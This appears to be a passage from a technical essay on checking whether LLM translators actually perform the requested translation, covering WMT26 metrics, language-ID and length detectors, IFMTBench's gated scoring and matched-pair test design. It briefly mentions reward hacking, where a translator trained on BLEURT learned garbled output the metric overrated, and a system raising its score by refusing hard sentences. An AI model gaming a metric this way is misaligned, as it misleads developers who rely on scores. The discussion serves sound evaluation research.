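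The 2026 findings, published at the conference in October, are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference programme. That fits what Guttmann and colleagues found. The gold standard was again human ratings of competition systems, now collected with the contrastive protocol.

One change comes closer to testing the level of a score. WMT added a task in which evaluation systems must decide whether each segment is free of errors and could be published without further human work. Approving the Canberra reply would be a plain mistake here, however it ranked against other translations. The measure of success is the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for guessing:

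MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of segments correctly labelled error-free and faulty, respectively. FP is the number of faulty segments labelled error-free, and FN is the number of error-free segments labelled faulty.

This test is also weak because wrong-task outputs are rare. Suppose 500 of 1,000 segments are error-free, and an evaluation system correctly classifies 400 of those and 400 of the faulty ones, for an MCC of 0.60. Suppose also that five of the faulty segments it caught are wrong-task outputs. A rival that approves those five but is otherwise identical has an MCC of 0.59. MCC also penalizes approving an output that answers a question instead of doing the task no more than approving one with a missing comma, if the annotators marked the comma as an error.

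### The objection that rare failures don't matter

Even so, a defender of current practice could argue that the tests have the right priorities. If a system does the wrong task in one segment out of a thousand, its users' experience depends almost entirely on the other 999. A metric that judges those well is useful, and one that judged them less accurately in order to catch a rare failure would be worse.

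This is largely correct for ranking good systems in major languages. But the MetricX-24 experiment suggests that the sacrifice is small, since the synthetic examples removed nearly all of the errors on unrelated text with a loss of 0.06 points. Failures also cluster, so a rate that is negligible across all users can be 62% for people translating Dinka, who aren't counted in an average over major languages.

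The objection is weakest where developers optimise a system against the metric, because an output that never occurred in the validation data can become common if the metric overrates it. This happened with the garbled hotel review when Yan and colleagues trained a translator on BLEURT. How often a failure occurs in ordinary data therefore doesn't predict how often it will occur after that kind of training. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) lists vulnerability to reward hacking as a known problem of both COMET and LLM judges.

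### The objection that challenge sets are artificial

If ordinary samples contain too few wrong-task outputs, researchers can construct them. In its 2026 call for challenge sets, WMT asks for examples that current metrics "do not evaluate well". Participants submit the examples, the developers' metrics score them along with the main test data, and the participants analyse the results.

Examples chosen because metrics fail on them can't show how often metrics fail in use. The 19% error rate of the weakest MetricX-24 version doesn't measure how often it misjudges real system output, because translation models seldom return a perfect human translation of an unrelated news story.

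This is a fair limit on what challenge sets can prove, but they answer a different question from ordinary samples. The share of outputs with an unnoticed failure is the product of two rates:

unnoticed failures = (how often the failure occurs) × (how often the metric misses it when it does)

An ordinary sample can estimate how often a failure occurs but contains too few failures to estimate how often the metric misses them. A challenge set contains enough failures to estimate the miss rate but cannot show how often they occur in ordinary output. Estimating how many failures a metric would miss in practice therefore requires both. For example, if 0.5% of outputs were unrelated to their source, a metric that misjudged 19% of those would miss about 950 per million outputs, and one that misjudged 1.3% would miss about 65.

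The calculation works only if the artificial examples resemble real failures. Researchers can make the examples more realistic by provoking real systems into failing and collecting the outputs, as Miceli-Barone and Sun did with their questions in 2024. The 2026 conference programme from Machine Translate includes a similar effort by Lisa Vasileva, a challenge set for refusals, overgeneration and hallucination in LLM translators. It is listed under tests of translation systems rather than tests of metrics, but the outputs it elicits could be used for both.

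Each entry in WMT's sample file for metric challenge sets has the two languages, the source, the candidate translations and any references, but no field for an instruction. A researcher can use this format to submit the Canberra reply as a bad translation, but not to check whether a metric scores the same output differently when the user's instruction changes.

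## What a check of task fidelity must detect

A German sentence that correctly answers a question is a failure if the instruction was to translate the question, so a check generally needs the instruction to judge task fidelity. But a developer who runs a translation service already knows that every request is for a translation into a particular language, so simple programs can detect many wrong-task outputs from the source and the output alone.

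| Wrong-task output | Sign | Cheapest detector | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the source | A question has become a statement | Final question mark | A translated request that ends in a full stop | An answer followed by a question to the user |
| Obeyed command | The output is far longer than the source | Length range | A very short source | A one-line poem |
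| Copied source | The output matches the source | Shared characters | Names, web addresses, code | A copy with some words translated |
| Wrong language | The words belong to another language | Language identification | A sentence valid in two related languages | A mixture of languages |
| Unrelated text | Few words correspond to the source | Word alignment | A free translation of an idiom | Text on the same topic |
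| Refusal | An apology, or no text at all | Phrase list, empty-output check | A source that contains an apology | A refusal in unexpected wording |
| Commentary | Text before or after the result | Phrase list, length range | A user who asked for notes | A brief note |

### Language and overlap with the source

Language identification programs do well on ordinary sentences but struggle to tell related languages apart. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collects short sentences that are valid in two languages, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is both Czech and Slovak. OpenLID labelled 91% of the Czech–Slovak sentences as Czech and GlotLID 83%, while FastText labelled 62% as Slovak. If a user had asked for Slovak, a check based on OpenLID would therefore wrongly reject most of these sentences. This is close to a worst case, because the sentences average only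 six words and use vocabulary common to both languages.

Changing the script causes a more complete failure. When Tichý and Libovický rewrote Russian, Ukrainian and other Cyrillic text in Latin letters, all three programs scored zero. If a user asked for Russian in Latin letters, the programs would reject every correct output.

A developer could accept either label for a pair of related languages, but the check would then miss Czech output when the user wanted Slovak. In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) instead added training data, merged some of the most confusable language varieties and introduced a label for noise. They also found that combining classifiers made the labels more precise but substantially reduced coverage of languages with little data. A task check with reduced coverage would reject correct translations into some of the languages where models already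 perform worst.

A single language label for the whole output can also hide a mixture of languages. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) describes a Czech "translation" that begins "Prior to becoming a Volunteer, I was a" before switching to Czech. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) measures language errors separately for tokens, lines and whole responses. Checking each line would catch an English note below a German translation, but it could miss the Czech example, which has both languages in one sentence.

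*TLPO* (2026) checks each word of a response. A word passes if all its characters belong to the target language's character set, and a response passes only if every word does. This check can find English words in a Japanese translation but not in a Czech one, because Czech also uses the Latin alphabet. Applied strictly, it would also reject a Russian translation that correctly keeps the name "iPhone".

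To detect copying, a program can compute chrF between the output and the source. One model in the study of multiword expressions returned "Warm in winter and cool in summer, Fen said" when asked for German. Language identification would flag this output too, but the overlap with the source shows that it is a copy rather than other English text. The check is less useful in rewriting tasks, because an unchanged copy is the right output when a user asks for spelling corrections to a text that has no errors.

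Unrelated text, by contrast, has few words that correspond to anything in the source. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) uses a word-alignment program to count source words with no counterpart in the translation and translated words with no support in the source. For the translation model Tower-7B, 11% to 19% of source words had no counterpart, depending on the target language, and 12% to 24% of output words had no support. A detector has to allow for at least that much mismatch in ordinary translations. In the Canberra example, only "What" in the source and "Canberra" in the reply lack a counterpart. That is one word in six on each side, so the reply would pass as a normal translation.

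### Length, wording and question marks

The normal ratio of output length to source length varies by language pair. A developer can estimate it from existing human translations and flag any output whose ratio falls outside the range that covers 99% of them. About 1% of similar correct translations would then trigger a false alarm. The check catches long notes, most poems written in response to "Write a poem about the sea", and empty outputs. Briakou and colleagues found that Phi-3 Medium and Aya 23 sometimes returned empty outputs instead of explaining a refusal. The check misses the Canberra reply, which has as many words as the question.

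A list of suspicious phrases can find shorter notes. Qian and Scherrer searched translations for words such as "explanation", "indicate" and "analysis", and also flagged any output that FastText placed in the wrong language with more than 60% confidence. When the prompt asked for only the target text, the word search flagged about 3% of outputs for most models. For one Qwen3 model, it flagged 2.8% with each of the three prompts they tried. Such a steady rate suggests that many of the flags were false alarms, caused by source texts whose correct translations contain those words.

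The results for Gemma 3 27B show how one fault can trigger the wrong detector. With the researchers' first prompt, the word search flagged 97.3% of outputs and the language check flagged 31.8%. Only 2.7% passed both checks, so every output flagged for language was also flagged for explanatory text. Most likely the model translated into the right language, but its English explanations outweighed the translations. When both detectors fire, a developer should remove the commentary and rerun the language check before concluding that the language is wrong.

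The simplest test for answered questions is whether the output ends in a question mark. Nearly all outputs from the commercial engines passed this test on the plain questions in WMT's 2024 test suite, so false alarms are rare when the source is a single question. Misses are a bigger concern, because an assistant may answer the question and then ask whether the user wants more detail. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* also reports that models sometimes asked for clarification when a prompt was garbled, and such a request can end in a question mark.

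Commands are harder to check than questions because no punctuation mark distinguishes "Schreibe ein Gedicht über das Meer" from a line of a poem about the sea. In longer texts, a program would have to match each question or command in the source with its counterpart in the output, which is nearly as hard as judging the translation.

### References for the wrong task

A check can also compare the output with references for both the right task and a likely wrong one. Miceli-Barone and Sun did this with translations and answers, and the method can rescue chrF in the Australia example. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra ist die Hauptstadt von Australien", with capitals and punctuation ignored as before:

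| Output | chrF, reference translation | chrF, reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| die hauptstadt von australien ist canberra | 81 | 87 |
| wie heißt australiens hauptstadt | 56 | 49 |

The answer is closer to the reference answer, and the translation is closer to the reference translation, so the comparison classifies both correctly.

The margins are only six and seven points, and they depend on how the reference answer is worded. If the reference answer were just "Canberra", the reply would score 48 against it and 81 against the translation, and the check would miss the failure. Using several reference answers, including full sentences, makes this less likely.

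The rate of false alarms depends on the metric. On plain questions, the commercial engines' outputs were closer to the reference translation than to the answers in 93% of cases under chrF++ but in only 70% under BLEU. These engines were almost certainly translating nearly everything, so most of the remaining 7% and 30% were probably false alarms.

The same approach works for summaries. In the earlier company report example, each summary scored much higher on ROUGE-1 against the reference of its own kind, so comparing the two scores identifies which kind of summary a model wrote. The method requires a second set of references and only detects wrong tasks that somebody anticipated.

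### Cases that need the instruction

Some failures can't be reliably detected from the output alone. A fluent answer to a question buried in a long email may be in the right language, have a plausible length and end with a question mark. A general summary may look just as good as a narrow one. Notes after a translation may be clutter or exactly what the user requested. In these cases the check needs a judge that receives the instruction, the source and the output.

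Merx and colleagues gave their judge all three and compared its scores for meaning and fit to the instruction with native speakers' ratings of 160 translations per language. The correlation for fit ranged from 0.82 in French to 0.54 in Khmer, so a judge that works well in one language may need separate validation in another.

Questions about the content are a poor substitute for questions about the task. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tests translations through reading comprehension. A language model writes questions about the source or reference, then answers them once from that text and once from the translation. The score is the average similarity between the paired answers. On paragraphs from literary works, the best version that used a reference picked the translation experts preferred in 65.0% of cases, compared with 62.2% for COMET.

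That approach is suited to detecting details lost from long texts, but it could easily miss an output that performs the wrong task. The Canberra reply gives the right answer to "Which country does the text mention?", and only a question such as "What does the writer want to know?" would reveal the error. If the model can answer in English from text in other languages, an untranslated copy of the source could also lead to correct answers to every question.

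When failures are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms. Suppose 500 of 100,000 outputs do the wrong task, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the correct outputs. It would raise 450 correct alarms and 1,990 false ones, so only 18% of its flags would be right. Sending only the flagged outputs to a judge would remove many false alarms and require about a fortieth as many judgments as checking everything, but the judge would never receive the wrong-task outputs that the detector missed. A sensible compromise is to also send the judge every output whose source contains a question or command, since a model is most likely to answer or obey those sources.

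### Constraint violations and IFMTBench

*IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests for constraint violations in translation with 7,344 items in seven languages. Of these, 4,506 have one constraint and 2,838 have several. A language model generated the items, and professional linguists reviewed them.

The benchmark treats some constraints as gates:

- *Glossary*: the output must contain the required terms. A program searches for them, and an LLM judge reconsiders any output that fails the search.
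- *Structure*: JSON, HTML, CSV or Markdown must remain valid and keep the same arrangement of fields or tags as the source.
- *Layout*: separators and placeholders must stay exactly as they were.
- *Code*: code within the text, and the tags around protected passages, must stay unchanged.

Style and use of background context are matters of degree, so a judge based on gpt-oss-120b grades them from 0 to 5, and the benchmark rescales the grades to between 0 and 1. The judge must also identify which kind of constraint it is grading, and the benchmark discards the grade if the judge gets this wrong.

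The score for an item is

score = (product of the gates) × (mean of the graded constraints)

Suppose a user asks for a formal translation of a JSON file and requires the translation to include a particular term. The output is valid JSON (1) but omits the term (0), and its style grade is 0.8. The score is the product of these values, 1 × 0 × 0.8 = 0, whereas a plain average would be (1 + 0 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6. If the output included the term, the score would be 0.8. Sun and colleagues argue that a plain average lets good style hide a broken requirement, and that a model trained on such a score could exploit this.

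They report translation quality separately, using xCOMET. The table shows six of their 15 models, with all scores out of 100:

| Model | Constraints, one per item | xCOMET, same items | Constraints, several per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 40.9 | 70.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 72.6 | 80.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.5 | 82.6 | 78.8 |
| gemma4 31B | 84.0 | 83.6 | 72.6 |
| Hy-MT2 A3B | 91.9 | 85.6 | 75.8 |
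| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 83.3 | 84.5 |

xCOMET rises by 10 points from Qwen3.5 0.8B to 4B, while the constraint score rises by 32. The two scales aren't directly comparable, so comparing gemma4 31B with Gemini 3.1 Pro is more convincing. Their xCOMET scores are almost equal, but Gemini scores 8 points higher on the constraints. A developer who looked only at xCOMET would miss that difference.

The paper also subtracts the constraint score from xCOMET to get an "alignment tax", and interprets a negative result as a sign that a model sacrifices fluency to follow instructions. This interpretation is doubtful because the two scores are on unrelated scales, so a difference of zero has no special meaning. Hy-MT2 A3B has a negative result but also the highest xCOMET score of all 15 models on these items, so there is little sign that it sacrificed fluency.

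Scores fall when items have several constraints, but some of this fall could occur even if combining constraints made none of them harder to follow. All five combinations in the benchmark include a glossary, so one missing term can zero any of these items. A model that passes each of two independent gates 90% of the time passes both only 81% of the time. But these effects can't explain all of Qwen3.5 0.8B's fall from 40.9 to 7.5, and the paper finds that preserving structure does become much harder in combination. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro scores only 0.72 out of 1 for structure on these items.

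General instruction-following benchmarks rank the 15 models much as IFMTBench does, with rank correlations of 0.92 for IFEval and 0.87 for IFBench, largely because small models do badly on everything. Among the top eight models, the correlations drop to 0.65 and 0.55. Sun and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks no longer predict translation behaviour at this level. However, neither correlation is statistically significant with eight models, and narrowing the range of ability tends to lower correlations anyway, so the data are too limited to show how well general benchmarks predict the order of strong models.

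Tencent developed both IFMTBench and the Hy-MT2 models. Its researchers may have trained the models for the same kinds of constraint that they chose to test, which would favour Hy-MT2 even if the training and test data didn't overlap. However, Gemini leads Hy-MT2 A3B by almost nine points on items with several constraints.

IFMTBench doesn't fully check task fidelity. If a model returns a JSON file untranslated, the file is still valid and keeps its structure. On an item whose only constraint is structure, the constraint score is therefore 1, because the formula treats an empty mean as 1. xCOMET has to catch the failure. The judge's grading guide does cover a few wrong-task outputs, with a zero for conversational filler in the wrong style and for translating the background summary as part of the text. A more general solution is an extra gate:

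score = T × (product of the gates) × (mean of the graded constraints)

Here T is 1 if the output attempts the requested task and 0 otherwise. The untranslated file would score 0, and the separate value of T would show that this was because the output did not attempt the translation.

### Scripts and checklists

The gates in IFMTBench follow the approach of IFEval, a 2023 benchmark that uses only instructions a script can check, such as a minimum word count. Scripts take little compute and are consistent, and their results don't depend on how polished the output is. But they can check only what somebody can define precisely. If a user asked for 400 words about dogs, an essay about cats could still pass a 400-word minimum.

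When such tests are translated into other languages, their prompts and required keywords need checking. Otherwise, a scoring script could fail a model for omitting a word that no speaker would use. For *IndicIFEval* (2026), which covers 14 Indian languages, annotators checked whether each prompt still made sense and kept its constraints, and whether required keywords suited the language. In one part of the benchmark, only 257 of 439 Assamese prompts passed. The researchers dropped faulty prompts and corrected keywords where only those were wrong.

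Checklists extend the approach to conditions that need judgement. Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation*, used one to build training data:

1. A language model extracts constraints that an existing reference translation already meets, such as "use exactly one sentence". This avoids impossible combinations.
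2. It turns each constraint into a yes-or-no question.
3. It writes a new translation that is supposed to follow some or all of the constraints.
4. It answers the questions about the new translation, and the researchers keep the translation only if every answer is yes.

About 56.5% of the candidates survived, with an average of 3.7 constraints each.

Using the same Qwen model for all four steps is the weak point. If the model misinterprets a constraint, it may produce a faulty translation and then approve it for the same reason. Chay-intr and colleagues reduced this risk in their final evaluation by adding judges from two other model families and native Thai raters. They also measured translation quality separately, with COMETKiwi, MetricX-24 and GEMBA, so they could detect poor translations that met the constraints. Their checklist includes conditions such as "return only the translation,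 no quotes", but a list made only of conditions can still omit the most basic check, whether the output is a translation at all.

### False alarms in the gates

A gate gives a zero to every output that its detector wrongly fails. If an output must pass five gates and each wrongly fails 2% of correct outputs, about 10% of correct outputs will score zero. The glossary gate is especially prone to errors because words change form. If a German glossary requires "Haus", a search for those exact letters fails on the correct plural "Häuser". The search can also wrongly pass an output. If the glossary requires "Vertrag" (contract), the search would find it inside "Vertragsstrafe" (contractual penalty).

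*Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (Dahan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an exact search misses in two collections of English–French scientific text. Exact forms accounted for only 62–63% of the term occurrences that the paper's system found. Matching dictionary forms, so that singulars and plurals count as the same word, raised this to 82–87%. Most of the rest were shortened terms and near-synonyms, such as "translation system" for "automatic translation system".

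Whether such a variant is an error depends on the glossary's purpose. If a company requires one form for trademark or safety reasons, any other form is a violation. If the glossary is only guidance, a translator may reasonably shorten a term after its first use, especially if the source does too. Dahan and colleagues found that instructing translation systems to follow a glossary improved accuracy and consistency but suppressed some of this valid variation. A strict glossary check would favor translations that lack this variation.

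The fallback judge in IFMTBench helps with inflected terms because it rechecks every output that fails the search. It doesn't recheck outputs that pass, so a required term in the wrong place can still get full credit. *TermJudge* (2026) is more thorough. It reduces words to their dictionary forms, uses a language model to find the translation of each occurrence of a term, and judges each one separately. This takes more computation, and both finding the translations and judging them can introduce errors.

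A gate that rejects all text outside the translation would penalize a model for supplying alternatives the user asked for. Briakou and colleagues suggest a structured output format that separates notes and alternatives from the main translation. A metric could then score only the translation, and a separate check could test whether the user wanted the rest. This prevents a useful note from lowering the translation score, but it doesn't solve refusals.

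An all-or-nothing score discards information even when it is correct. A translation that misses one of ten glossary terms gets the same zero as one that misses all ten. That may be fine for a publisher who can't use either version, but a developer trying to improve a weak model would learn more from the share of terms it got right.

### One score or two

A combined score also doesn't show how a system fails. Suppose system A does the wrong task on 10% of requests, and its outputs on the rest average 0.90. System B always attempts the requested task and averages 0.81. If wrong-task outputs score zero, both systems have a combined score of 0.81. Someone translating safety notices might strongly prefer B, while someone who reviews every translation might prefer A.

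Reporting the failure rate and translation quality separately makes this choice possible. But if the quality average covers only attempted translations, a system could raise its score by refusing the hardest sentences. Comparing quality only on sentences that both systems attempted prevents this, as long as the failure rates appear beside the result.

A program still needs a single number to choose an output or reward a model in training. The product rule works here if the gates are accurate, because a high score elsewhere can't make up for doing the wrong task. Separate scores are more useful in reports for people, since nobody can recover them from a combined average. A developer can still compute the product from the scores for each output.

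### A test with matched pairs

Researchers also need to test the check itself, using right-task and wrong-task outputs that are equally fluent. If the task is translation and the test set contains polished translations and clumsy answers, a judge could get every item right just by preferring good writing.

The simplest way to guarantee this is to use the same texts for both, and change the instruction:

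| Output | "Translate this question into German" | "Answer this question in German" |
|---|---|---|
| Was ist die Hauptstadt von Australien? | pass | fail |
| Die Hauptstadt von Australien ist Canberra. | fail | pass |

Each output is judged against two instructions, one it follows and one it doesn't, so differences in fluency, length or truth can't be used to predict the correct verdict. A check that ignores the instruction gets exactly half the verdicts right. A stricter measure gives credit for an output only if both verdicts are correct, in which case random guessing scores 25% and a check that ignores the instruction scores zero.

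Miceli-Barone and Sun have already produced much of the material for such a test, and some of their reference answers are false. The false answers are useful because they are still attempts to answer the question. If a check fails "Die Hauptstadt von Australien ist Sydney" under the second instruction, it is testing factual accuracy rather than task fidelity.

The same design works for copying, with "Return this text unchanged" as the other instruction, and for output in the wrong language, with requests for Russian and Ukrainian. It suits refusals less well because users rarely ask for them. Instead, people could rate the fluency of translations and refusals without seeing the source or instruction, and the researchers could keep only pairs with similar ratings and lengths.

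The set also needs poor attempts at the right task. For example, "Was sein die Hauptstadt von Australien?" should pass under the first instruction despite its bad grammar. Without such items, a check could score well by rejecting anything that looks bad, and in practice it would then mistake weak translations for attempts at the wrong task.

Researchers would need correct outputs that resemble failures to measure false alarms. Examples include an unchanged web address, a sentence valid in both Czech and Slovak, a translated apology, a translated passage that contains a question and its answer, and a translation with notes that the user requested. Some items should come from real system failures, since examples that researchers write may be tidier and easier to detect. Researchers should also hold back a few kinds of failure while they tune the check, which was not done in the test of MetricX-24.

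Results should list misses and false alarms separately for each kind of failure and each language, which requires a fairly large set of examples. If a check misses none of 300 answered questions, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With only 30 examples, it could be close to 10%.
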